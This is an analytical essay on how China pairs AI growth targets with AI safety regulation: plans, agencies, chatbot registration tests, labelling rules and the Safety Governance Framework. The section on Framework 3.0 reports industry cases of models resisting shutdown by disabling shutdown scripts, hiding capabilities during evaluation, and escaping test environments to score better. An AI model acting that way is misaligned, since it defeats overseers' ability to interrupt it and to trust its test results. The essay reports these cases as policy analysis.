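# Can China pursue AI growth and AI safety together?

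## China's plan for growth through AI and the bodies that run it

China's government wants artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity in factories, farms, offices and public services, and it has set deadlines for most of that change. It also says that AI must stay safe and under human control. Officials join the two aims in a stock phrase, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which means that the state plans growth and security together and sacrifices neither for the other.

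Whether China can pursue AI growth and AI safety together depends largely on what "together" means. In the weakest sense, the two aims are consistent on paper, so an official can carry out the growth policy in full without breaching the safety policy. Careful drafting can achieve this. In a stronger sense, AI use grows and protection against its harms improves over the same years. Judging whether this happens takes evidence about firms and regulators. In the most demanding sense, China continues to pursue both aims after a serious accident, when leaders must decide quickly whether to keep promoting the technology or hold it back. There is little evidence on this beyond how Chinese leaders reacted to earlier accidents in other industries.

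### Growth by spreading AI

In Chinese AI policy, "development" mainly means getting the technology used. It also includes building the world's most capable model, but that goal takes up much less of the planning documents than foreign talk of an AI race would suggest.

The AI Plus programme sets this course. The government announced it in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its contents and timetable in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a document addressed to every province and ministry. The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Manufacturers are to use AI from design and pilot testing to production and after-sales service. AI is also to help farmers with breeding and crop management, clinics with diagnosis, and local governments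 with paperwork and public tenders. Eight further sections deal with what these plans need, such as data, chips, skilled people, open-source software and money, and one of the eight concerns security.

The State Council set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. By 2027, "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" should have a penetration rate above 70 percent. Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and robots, and agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90 percent, and the "intelligent economy" should have become a major source of growth. The aim for 2035 is that China will have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, with no number attached.

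It also left open what these are percentages of. The South China Morning Post's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI into 90 percent of China's economy, which is a much bolder claim than the original. If the target counts devices, much of the progress toward it will come from consumers replacing old phones. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quotes an official as saying that more than 100 million AI-enabled phones, computers and similar devices were shipped in the first half of 2026. A country could reach 90 percent on such a measure with little change in factory productivity.

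Ministries have since turned the programme into policies for single sectors, where the goals are easier to check. Under the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy. They also aim to have "three to five general purpose large models" in deep use across manufacturing. This second goal suggests that officials assume a handful of good general models will be available and are focusing on applying them.

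The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026–2030, follows the same line and puts AI at the centre of its account of growth. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a chapter on AI Plus and calls for China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". However, none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures the adoption of AI. The nearest is the share of core digital industries in gross domestic product (GDP), which should rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. Each indicator is either "binding", meaning that the state holds officials to it, or "anticipatory", meaning that the state expects the result and will create conditions for it. Forest coverage is binding, but the digital share is anticipatory, so the plan sets no binding target for AI.

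The government also lists "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" among the research it will encourage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, notes that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, need not mean everything that the English one does. It treats the wording as deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies no date and no confidence in any one route. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post, points out that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and suggests that the drafters did not understand what it means. They may equally have understood it and preferred not to commit themselves, and the passage is too short to show which.

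Beijing still cares about the leading edge of AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comment, adds that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, which helps explain why so much of it concerns self-reliance. But the plan proposes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, where an American company might announce a giant data centre for training. Planners also want industry-specific models to develop alongside general ones, which suggests they are not focused solely on AGI.

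### Models, weights and computing power

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of text, code or images and adjusting the weights until its output improves. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Frontier models raise the most serious safety concerns and the highest commercial hopes.

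Chinese sources differ on how close the country is to that frontier. State television places Chinese models in the world's first tier, according to a technology site's summary of the broadcast, IT之家's *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (2026). But the industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) acknowledges that China is still catching up in some technologies and is short of computing power. Chinese developers are also racing one another. An engineer at the start-up MiniMax told the broadcaster that companies aimed for a new model every three months in late 2025 and now release one every four to six weeks.

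A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) private and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the service. It can instead publish them as open weights, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter. Chinese officials usually say "open source", a term that strictly also covers the code and sometimes the data behind a model. Open weights suit a policy of spreading AI because a factory can run a free model on its own computers and adapt it to its own machinery without sending data to anyone. The State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions. By mid-2026, officials counted more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of open-source models worldwide.

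Computing power is the capacity of chips, mostly in data centres, to do calculations. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of it in one long run. Answering users' questions, which engineers call inference, takes a little each time but goes on continuously, so using AI throughout industry requires a large and steady supply. Officials measure the supply in EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) puts China's capacity for AI at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent on the year. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives a figure of 2,185 for three months earlier. The country therefore added about 400 EFLOPS in one quarter, more than a third of its total capacity a year before. These figures measure installed capacity, not the quality of the chips or how heavily they are used.

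The favoured Chinese measure of AI use is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Models in China handled about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026), from the website of the *People's Daily*. State television's figure for June is over 500 trillion. A more than threefold rise within three months is doubtful, and a change in how tokens are counted may explain part of it. Agents also explain part of it, because they search, reread and call other programs many times to finish one job. Token counts therefore measure activity and are a poor guide to value, since a failed task can use as many tokens as a successful one. Electricity data, which come from outside the AI industry, also show fast growth, though far less than the thousandfold rise in tokens. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长*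 (2026), citing the power companies' association, reports that internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours in the first part of 2026, over 40 percent more than a year earlier.

### Why Beijing wants the growth

China's leaders have economic reasons to look for new sources of growth. GDP grew 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, within the year's target of around 4.5 to 5 percent (Li, *China's GDP expands 4.6%*, 2026), but that growth looks uneven. Official statistics show that fixed-asset investment fell 7.2 percent, private investment 10.4 percent and property development 20.6 percent (中国网, *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%*, 2026), while high-tech manufacturing rose 14.3 percent. The statistics bureau credits "new growth drivers" with more than 40 percent of all growth (Xinhua, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*, 2026), but that category includes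 much besides AI.

China's AI industry is still small. Officials put the core industry's sales at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), which is under one percent of a GDP of some 140 trillion yuan, and sales overstate value added. The strongest economic argument for AI Plus is that a modest productivity gain across manufacturing could noticeably raise GDP growth, whereas selling models cannot for some years.

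Official figures given as "more than X" are low-risk for the officials who announce them but nearly useless for tracking change from one half-year to the next. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) gave the 1.2 trillion yuan figure in December 2026, along with a count of more than 6,600 companies. But the industry minister, Li Lecheng, had already given the same sum in March, for the year 2025, with 6,200 companies. Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) reported it then, and China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) puts the growth over 2024 at 40 percent. Officials also put the share of larger manufacturers that use AI at "over 30 percent" in both July and December.

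The best-known forecast has a related problem, because its ambition depends on which industries are counted. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said "AI-related industries" would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030. Reaching 10 trillion from the 1.2 trillion of 2025 would take growth of about 53 percent a year for five years. The NDRC's own spokesman put current growth at a little over 30 percent, according to the Hong Kong business paper 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, and at that pace 1.2 trillion becomes roughly 4.5 trillion. Zheng was almost certainly using a wider definition. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, describes one from a research institute under MIIT, which covers industries "powered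 by" AI and comes to 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025. From that base, reaching 10 trillion takes only 16 percent a year. The projection is therefore extremely ambitious under the narrower definition but modest under the wider one, which would let officials announce success in 2030 without much having changed.

AI may also be the wrong remedy for China's economic problems. The Five-Year Plan acknowledges that demand is sluggish and that "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand is acute". Retail sales of consumer goods grew by only 1.1 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Smarter factories add to supply, and if they shed workers they may weaken demand further. The plan's repeated references to AI and employment reflect this worry. The consumption part of AI Plus, which covers companion apps, household robots and new phones, is partly meant to raise demand, but it is probably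 the weaker half of the programme.

### How a central goal becomes local action

Beijing sets the direction, but provinces and cities do most of the spending and nearly all of the implementation. Under the Five-Year Plan, each province writes its own plan and submits it to the NDRC, which checks that it fits the national one. Provinces then review city and county plans in the same way. Officials divide binding targets among named offices. For industrial goals, which are mostly anticipatory rather than binding, officials are supposed to create favourable conditions and leave the rest to companies.

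The government of Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of over 30 million people, issued its AI plan on 31 July. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the national goal of over 90 percent penetration word for word and adds a local target of a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. In the same sentence as the local target, the city promises a "basically sound" system of safety governance. An earlier draft by the city's planners, 重庆市发展和改革委员会's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, has a full chapter on keeping AI safe and controllable. But the city set numerical targets for growth and described its safety goal only in general terms. That difference matters in a system that relies on reported figures.

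The Beijing city government wants its data centres to use electricity more efficiently. Its *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划* sets a target of 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour by 2030, up from 5 million in 2025. That target is anticipatory, meaning it is not binding, but there is a binding limit on the electricity that existing data centres lose to cooling and other overheads.

Governments fund these targets by buying computing services, leasing capacity to smaller firms at reduced cost and investing through state funds, including a national AI fund that MIIT counts on to draw in private capital. The State Council asks for more public procurement and for "patient" capital that can wait years for a return. It also wants systems that tolerate failed trials. Such tolerance matters because a manager who loses public money on an experiment may be held personally responsible, which makes it safer to buy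 nothing new.

State-owned firms make convenient first customers for AI because they can place large orders before a product has proved itself in the open market. They include the electricity grids, the oil majors, the telecoms operators and the biggest banks. When the NDRC and National Energy Administration issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), the state already controlled most of the companies that could act on it. The Five-Year Plan lists intended uses such as balancing the power grid, exploring for oil and gas, and forecasting the output of wind and solar farms.

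The Communist Party appoints and promotes local leaders, and it judges them partly on results in their area. Every region must now include its progress on the plan in its work reports to the Party's Central Committee. A mayor who hopes to be promoted within a few years has good reason to favour results that superiors can see, such as a new data centre, a robot factory or a high adoption rate. Preventing an accident gives the mayor nothing similar to show them. Party leaders have complained about showpiece projects for decades, and the plan instructs officials to hold "a correct view of political achievements". The Party keeps repeating this instruction, which suggests that it has not been enough to outweigh the incentive.

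This shows most clearly in computing centres. In July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman cited researchers' estimates that the national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment over the five years, and in the same briefing warned localities not to rush in all at once. At the time, about 71 percent of the racks in the country's data centres held equipment. Racks can sit empty in one place while people elsewhere complain of scarce computing power, because advanced chips are harder to get than racks. But the empty racks do suggest that some local governments built data centres before looking for users.

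The central government has begun to take back some of the discretion it once gave local governments and ministries. A National Development Planning Law came into force on 12 March 2026, and the commentary *National Development Planning Law* (2026) places it in a longer trend in this direction, with more weight on implementation and less on policy experiments. If this works, provinces will copy one another's mistakes less often, but they may also try fewer new things. Local trials have long been one way for Beijing to learn what a policy does before applying it nationwide.

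### Who does what, and with what force

Senior Party leaders decide the main points of policy before any state body votes or issues a document. Below them, several agencies promote or control AI, and some do both.

The NDRC is the state's economic planning body. It drafts the five-year and annual plans, steers large investments such as the computing network, and coordinates AI Plus across government. MIIT promotes and regulates industry. It runs the manufacturing side of AI Plus, oversees telecoms and computing networks, and helps write technical rules. Its vice minister said in August 2026 that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology organises state research programmes and has led on rules for the ethical review of research. It has a smaller role in AI Plus, which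 is more about using AI than about discovery.

The main body on the control side is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and much of AI. It answers to both the Party leadership and the government. It also runs the registration system, under which many companies must file an algorithm or generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. TC260 is the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI safety standards. Its members come from agencies, research institutes and companies. It has no power to punish anyone, and its influence comes from the detail in its standards. For example, where a regulation requires "safe" training data, a TC260 standard can specify how many samples to test and what counts as a failure.

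The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee makes most laws in between. NDRC (2026), the annual planning report, shows that the State Council usually entrusts the planners with a draft, which they submit to the deputies for deliberation. WilmerHale's *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), a law firm commentary, explains that the Party leadership has largely fixed the draft's contents by then. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported that deputies approved the Five-Year Plan and adopted the planning law on the same day.

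The documents these bodies issue differ in force. A law comes from the NPC or its Standing Committee, overrides anything a ministry writes, and can carry heavy penalties. A departmental measure comes from the CAC or a ministry, often from several together. It also binds companies, but it must stay within existing law, and a ministry can create only modest fines on its own authority. Most AI-specific rules are departmental measures, because agencies can issue and revise them much faster than the legislature can pass a statute, though in July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman promised quicker work on a general AI law. A standard is a technical specification. Many standards are formally voluntary but gain force when a measure refers to them or when the official reviewing a registration expects companies to meet them.

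China's development plans are addressed to officials, so a company doesn't break the law by missing a target in one. That remains true under the new planning law, which gives plans legal backing, according to Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026). Changing the Five-Year Plan midway now requires a State Council proposal, the Party Central Committee's approval and a vote of the NPC Standing Committee. AI Plus doesn't bind companies either, because the State Council issued it as "opinions", a form of instruction to ministries and lower governments. A manufacturer that ignores it loses at most a subsidy or a state customer. By contrast, the CAC can order a company to stop if it launches a public chatbot without a required registration, because that breaks a binding rule.

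## What China means by AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies and disorder, so translators have to pick one. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 chose "safety" for the English edition of its main guidance on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). A law firm's summary of the same document, Mark's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), uses "security" in its title.

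*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and officials use it for at least four concerns: control of political content, national security, ordinary harms to users, and frontier risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models. They often group these concerns together. For example, one sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) promises prompt action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and the survival of humanity. But a company's duties differ greatly from one concern to another. A public chatbot must pass a detailed test of its political content before launch, while most of what officials have written about frontier risk is advice.

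### Political content and the registration system

The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages the country's image. Besides censorship, the measures deal with discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

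Under Article 17, any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a registration. Officials apply this to nearly every chatbot open to the public. The technical detail comes from TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became the basis of a national standard. For a company with its own model, the process runs roughly as follows:

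1. The company checks its training data. It samples each source and drops any in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers then read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole set, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. It builds a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which together cover 31 named risks.
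3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions.
4. It writes up the results as a security assessment and sends them to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, keyword list and test questions.
5. The provincial office reviews the file, tries out the model itself and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which decides.
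6. The company also files its algorithm in a separate online system, stating what the algorithm does and where the company uses it. It must display the resulting number on its website or app.

An app that merely calls someone else's registered model goes through a lighter procedure at the provincial level.

Samm Sacks (2026), a China specialist at the think tank New America, writes in a *Financial Times* column that the main purpose of the official review is to check models against China's censorship requirements. The question bank supports her view. It must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks that concern political values and the nine that concern discrimination, but only 20 on each of the other 14, which include commercial wrongdoing and privacy.

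TC260 also wanted to stop companies from making a model safe by having it refuse everything. Each company must therefore prepare at least 500 harmless questions, many of them on sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked.

The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A steelworks can run a model on its own production line, and a hospital can use one for internal paperwork, without registering it. Much of the AI Plus programme is therefore exempt from the political test, so the strictest part of Chinese AI regulation does not constrain most industrial growth. The exemption also allows a developer to train a very capable model and use it internally without review under these rules.

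### National security

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September 2026 that sorts AI risks into six categories. Channing Lee summarises it in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI down.

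For Chen, political content is itself a matter of national security. But national security also covers espionage, sabotage and dependence on foreign suppliers, and companies have separate duties to address these risks. Under the current Cybersecurity Review Measures, in effect since 2022, an operator of critical infrastructure must judge before buying a product whether it could endanger national security. If so, the operator applies to a review office run by the CAC and submits its risk analysis and the draft contract. The office has ten working days to decide whether to open a review and normally another 30 to reach a preliminary finding. One of its criteria is whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt supply. A power grid company that buys an AI system to balance its network could fall under these rules even though the public never interacts with the system.

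The same worry about supply appears in version 3.0 of TC260's Framework, which is mostly a technical document. Alongside faulty software components and the misuse of agents, TC260 lists the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. This classification is natural in Chinese, though American chip controls would hardly count as a safety risk in an English-language discussion of AI safety. As a result, a company that switches to domestic chips has improved its *anquan*, even if its model behaves exactly as it did before.

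### Ordinary harms to users

More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The risks most of them are likely to face are fraud, invasion of privacy, faked images and harm to children.

The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, deal with faked content. A company whose service generates text, pictures, sound or video must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find it. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects other traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected AI content. Users must declare AI content they post. A provider may give a customer a copy without the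 visible label, but it must first explain the customer's responsibilities and must keep a record for at least six months.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement in 2026 partly to labelling. Labels are easy to police because an inspector can notice a missing one without access to the model. They are weaker against determined fraudsters, who can strip metadata or film a screen. The labelling measures also set no fines, so regulators have to punish offenders under other laws.

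Officials have been tougher on companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or lover. A 2026 regulation permits them in principle but bars virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Chinese technology companies told Sacks in the summer of 2026 that they were anxious about complying, and some had withdrawn their companions from app stores. She also reports that the Supreme People's Court ruled in September 2026 that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in cases ranging from self-driving cars to price discrimination.

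TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 address some of the same issues, but the committee describes them as a reference document. They advise users to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and warn against addiction. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) summarizes the guidelines.

### Frontier risk in three versions of the Framework

China's fullest official account of frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, guided by the CAC, has issued a version during national cybersecurity week each September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre among the drafters of version 3.0, alongside research institutes and companies.

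| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Flaws in models, data and systems; misuse online and in the physical world; effects on opinion and ethics | Adds wider social effects, including on jobs, and principles for grading risks | Adds separate sections on agents, robots and AI-driven cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | A future possibility, listed under ethics | Prevention becomes one of five governing principles | Also a present technical fault, with reported examples |
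| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | Own risk section and a long annex |
| Open-source models | Flaws in a base model spread to products built on it | More attention to misuse of open models | Weaknesses of open and closed models side by side |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

The treatment of loss of control has changed most. In version 1.0, TC260 listed it last among the risks and said AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for power. In version 2.0, the committee added a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) presents this as part of a broader shift from keeping a fixed list of risks to managing AI throughout its life.

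In version 3.0, TC260 still lists escape from human control as a possible long-term consequence of AI, but similar behaviour now also appears near the front, among ordinary model defects such as making up facts. A text box describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed they were being evaluated and hid what they could do. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to score better. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, not its own tests, but concludes from them that developers can no longer assume that people can interrupt a model or trust its test results. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

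Agents are the other main addition. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed by state television, explains in Chinese Press' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. TC260 divides the dangers into stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, tampered tools and corrupted memory. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account could do damage through any of these without being especially intelligent. Most are conventional security problems that a company has commercial reasons to fix. Loss of control is harder to leave to the market because much of the harm would fall on others.

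TC260 has become more specific about open-source models without becoming hostile to them. Version 2.0 came out after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had released powerful models for anyone to download. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, read it partly as a response to the spread of such models. In version 3.0, TC260 first criticises closed models for opaque rules that outsiders cannot audit, then notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot send a fix to every copy. State television's interviewer said the new version also sets red lines for people who download and use open models.

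Those lines have no legal force of their own. Mark described version 1.0 as non-binding. Wen said version 3.0 is not mandatory, but called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. It may therefore influence a firm that needs the CAC's approval for its next product, but the firm can also guess which parts officials care about most.

TC260's Version 3.0 gives development and safety equal weight, but the same sentence makes innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and the goal, so an official could quote it to support almost any decision.

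### Speeches, plans and a law

Much of this language comes from Xi Jinping. In April 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for laws, ethical rules and a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2026, repeats that sequence almost exactly, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. Yet the new plan gives just three examples of AI risks, "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", all of them ordinary harms to users. Like the growth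 goals, these clauses have no binding targets.

Xi was more direct in a 2026 speech, in which he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and then listed the same monitoring and emergency systems. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, quotes the speech. Two months later, TC260 copied this passage nearly word for word into version 3.0. Chinese officials can therefore raise loss of control without political risk, which matters in China, but that doesn't mean anyone is required to act on it.

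The legislature has also added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the clause as a valuable statutory basis for later rules. *AI Safety in China #23*, another Concordia AI newsletter, calls it mainly a policy signal that places no new obligations on developers. Both readings can be right, because the clause is addressed to the state and will affect companies only if ministries base rules on it. China still has no official draft of a general AI law.

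China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, at least by its own description. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. The British institute is part of a government department and tests frontier models. The Chinese association is a network of existing research bodies and has no power to make a company submit a model. Unlike its English name, its Chinese name puts development before safety and describes the body as a research network (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation promoted by Beijing will replace the association as China's main voice abroad, which would mean the association's job was largely diplomatic.

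### A chatbot that is politically faultless but helps with a cyberattack

A chatbot could avoid every political mistake, pass every question in the official bank and display its registration number, yet still write working attack code for anyone who asks.

This chatbot is unsafe by the standard of Framework 3.0. TC260 describes almost exactly this danger, in which unskilled people use everyday language to instruct an AI to carry out a complex attack. Chen Yixin's ministry would presumably also object if the attack targeted a Chinese power station.

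The chatbot could still get through registration, because the 31 risks in the 2024 requirements don't include help with hacking. In the document's opening, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test questions or pass mark. An examiner at a provincial CAC office might try a few hacking prompts anyway, but the written requirements give the company little reason to prepare for them.

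Other rules apply once someone misuses the service. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must warn the user or restrict or suspend the service, and must also keep records and report the matter. The Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone from giving technical help to a person they know is attacking a network. These duties apply only once the company knows about the misuse, and by then the attacker may already have the code.

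*AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. So the state has people who know how to run such tests. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China's technical centre, admitted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' guardrails and for hidden backdoors in open-source components.

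The gap looks fairly easy to narrow. TC260 could add a few hundred questions about cyberattacks to the question bank and set a pass mark, as it has done for politics, probably without a new law. Good tests of hacking skill are harder to write than tests of political answers because people may request the same code for defence or attack. But even a crude test would catch a chatbot that helps anyone who asks.

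### Whether Chinese "safety" is mostly censorship

Lee argues that Americans misunderstand China's AI debate when they assume it matches their own. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast capabilities should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In China, she says, the tension is between speed and control, and leaders most fear that AI will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order. She accepts that some Chinese researchers and officials work on frontier risk, but thinks they have much less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Companies follow the same priorities because a politically sensitive answer can endanger their business now, while a catastrophe remains hypothetical. Lee also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

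Sacks objects to a cruder claim she often hears from Western commentators, that American researchers want to protect humanity and China only wants to protect the Communist Party. She says censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation, but she points to a frontier-risk report linked to the CAC, also from September 2026, which covers risks ranging from attacks on power, transport and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. The report calls for evaluation before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and she thinks a reader could mistake it for an American or European memo. She also thinks China's companion chatbot rules go further than their Western equivalents.

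The two writers agree on most of the facts but emphasize different evidence. The policy documents support Sacks's view, since each new version of the Framework discusses frontier risk at greater length and in more concrete terms. But the requirements a company must meet before launch mostly concern content control, as Lee would expect.

Sacks's best evidence that "safety" in China means more than censorship is probably the rules on companion chatbots. Protecting teenagers from a manipulative virtual partner has little to do with the Party's survival, and the rules were strict enough that firms withdrew products. Her evidence on frontier risk is weaker because it consists of reports and guidance, which show what officials worry about but not what they will enforce. The think tank that found the weak safeguards in coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered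 it unlikely in the near term.

Lee also separates the powerful censorship bureaucracy from the marginal group of frontier-risk specialists a little too sharply. As she mentions, the CAC both runs the registration system and guides the Framework. It already has the staff, the legal power and the companies' attention, and it could use them against a dangerous model as readily as against a politically unacceptable one. If the CAC refused to register a politically acceptable model because the model was too good at hacking, that would be strong evidence for Sacks's view, but Sacks's column does not include such a case.

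## The official argument that growth and safety support each other

Chinese officials argue that growth and safety help each other, so the state can have both if it plans well. They seldom describe the two as a trade-off. Their phrase for this, "coordinating development and security", is older than the AI boom. The Communist Party called it a major principle of government at its 2017 congress, and officials have since applied it to food, energy and finance. Xi Jinping had already told a cybersecurity meeting in 2016 that security was the precondition for development and that development guaranteed security.

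The case for applying the phrase to AI is scattered across speeches, court documents and articles by legal scholars. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. A country that falls behind in AI becomes less secure, so growth serves security.
2. People and firms adopt only technology they trust, so safety serves growth.
3. Where the two aims still pull apart, the state can change its rules quickly enough to keep them in balance.

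Growth and safety could support each other in general and still conflict over a particular decision. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that the state can rebalance them in time. The long-promised AI Law and a September 2026 court opinion on who pays when AI causes harm both test that claim.

### Falling behind as the greatest insecurity

Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on law and AI at Tsinghua University, explained the new court opinion on state television in September 2026. "Failing to develop is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全), he said. He said the biggest dispute during drafting was about the fear that rules would hold back technology and industry. In response, he compared rules to a seat belt and said that industry can develop quickly only once the rules are clear.

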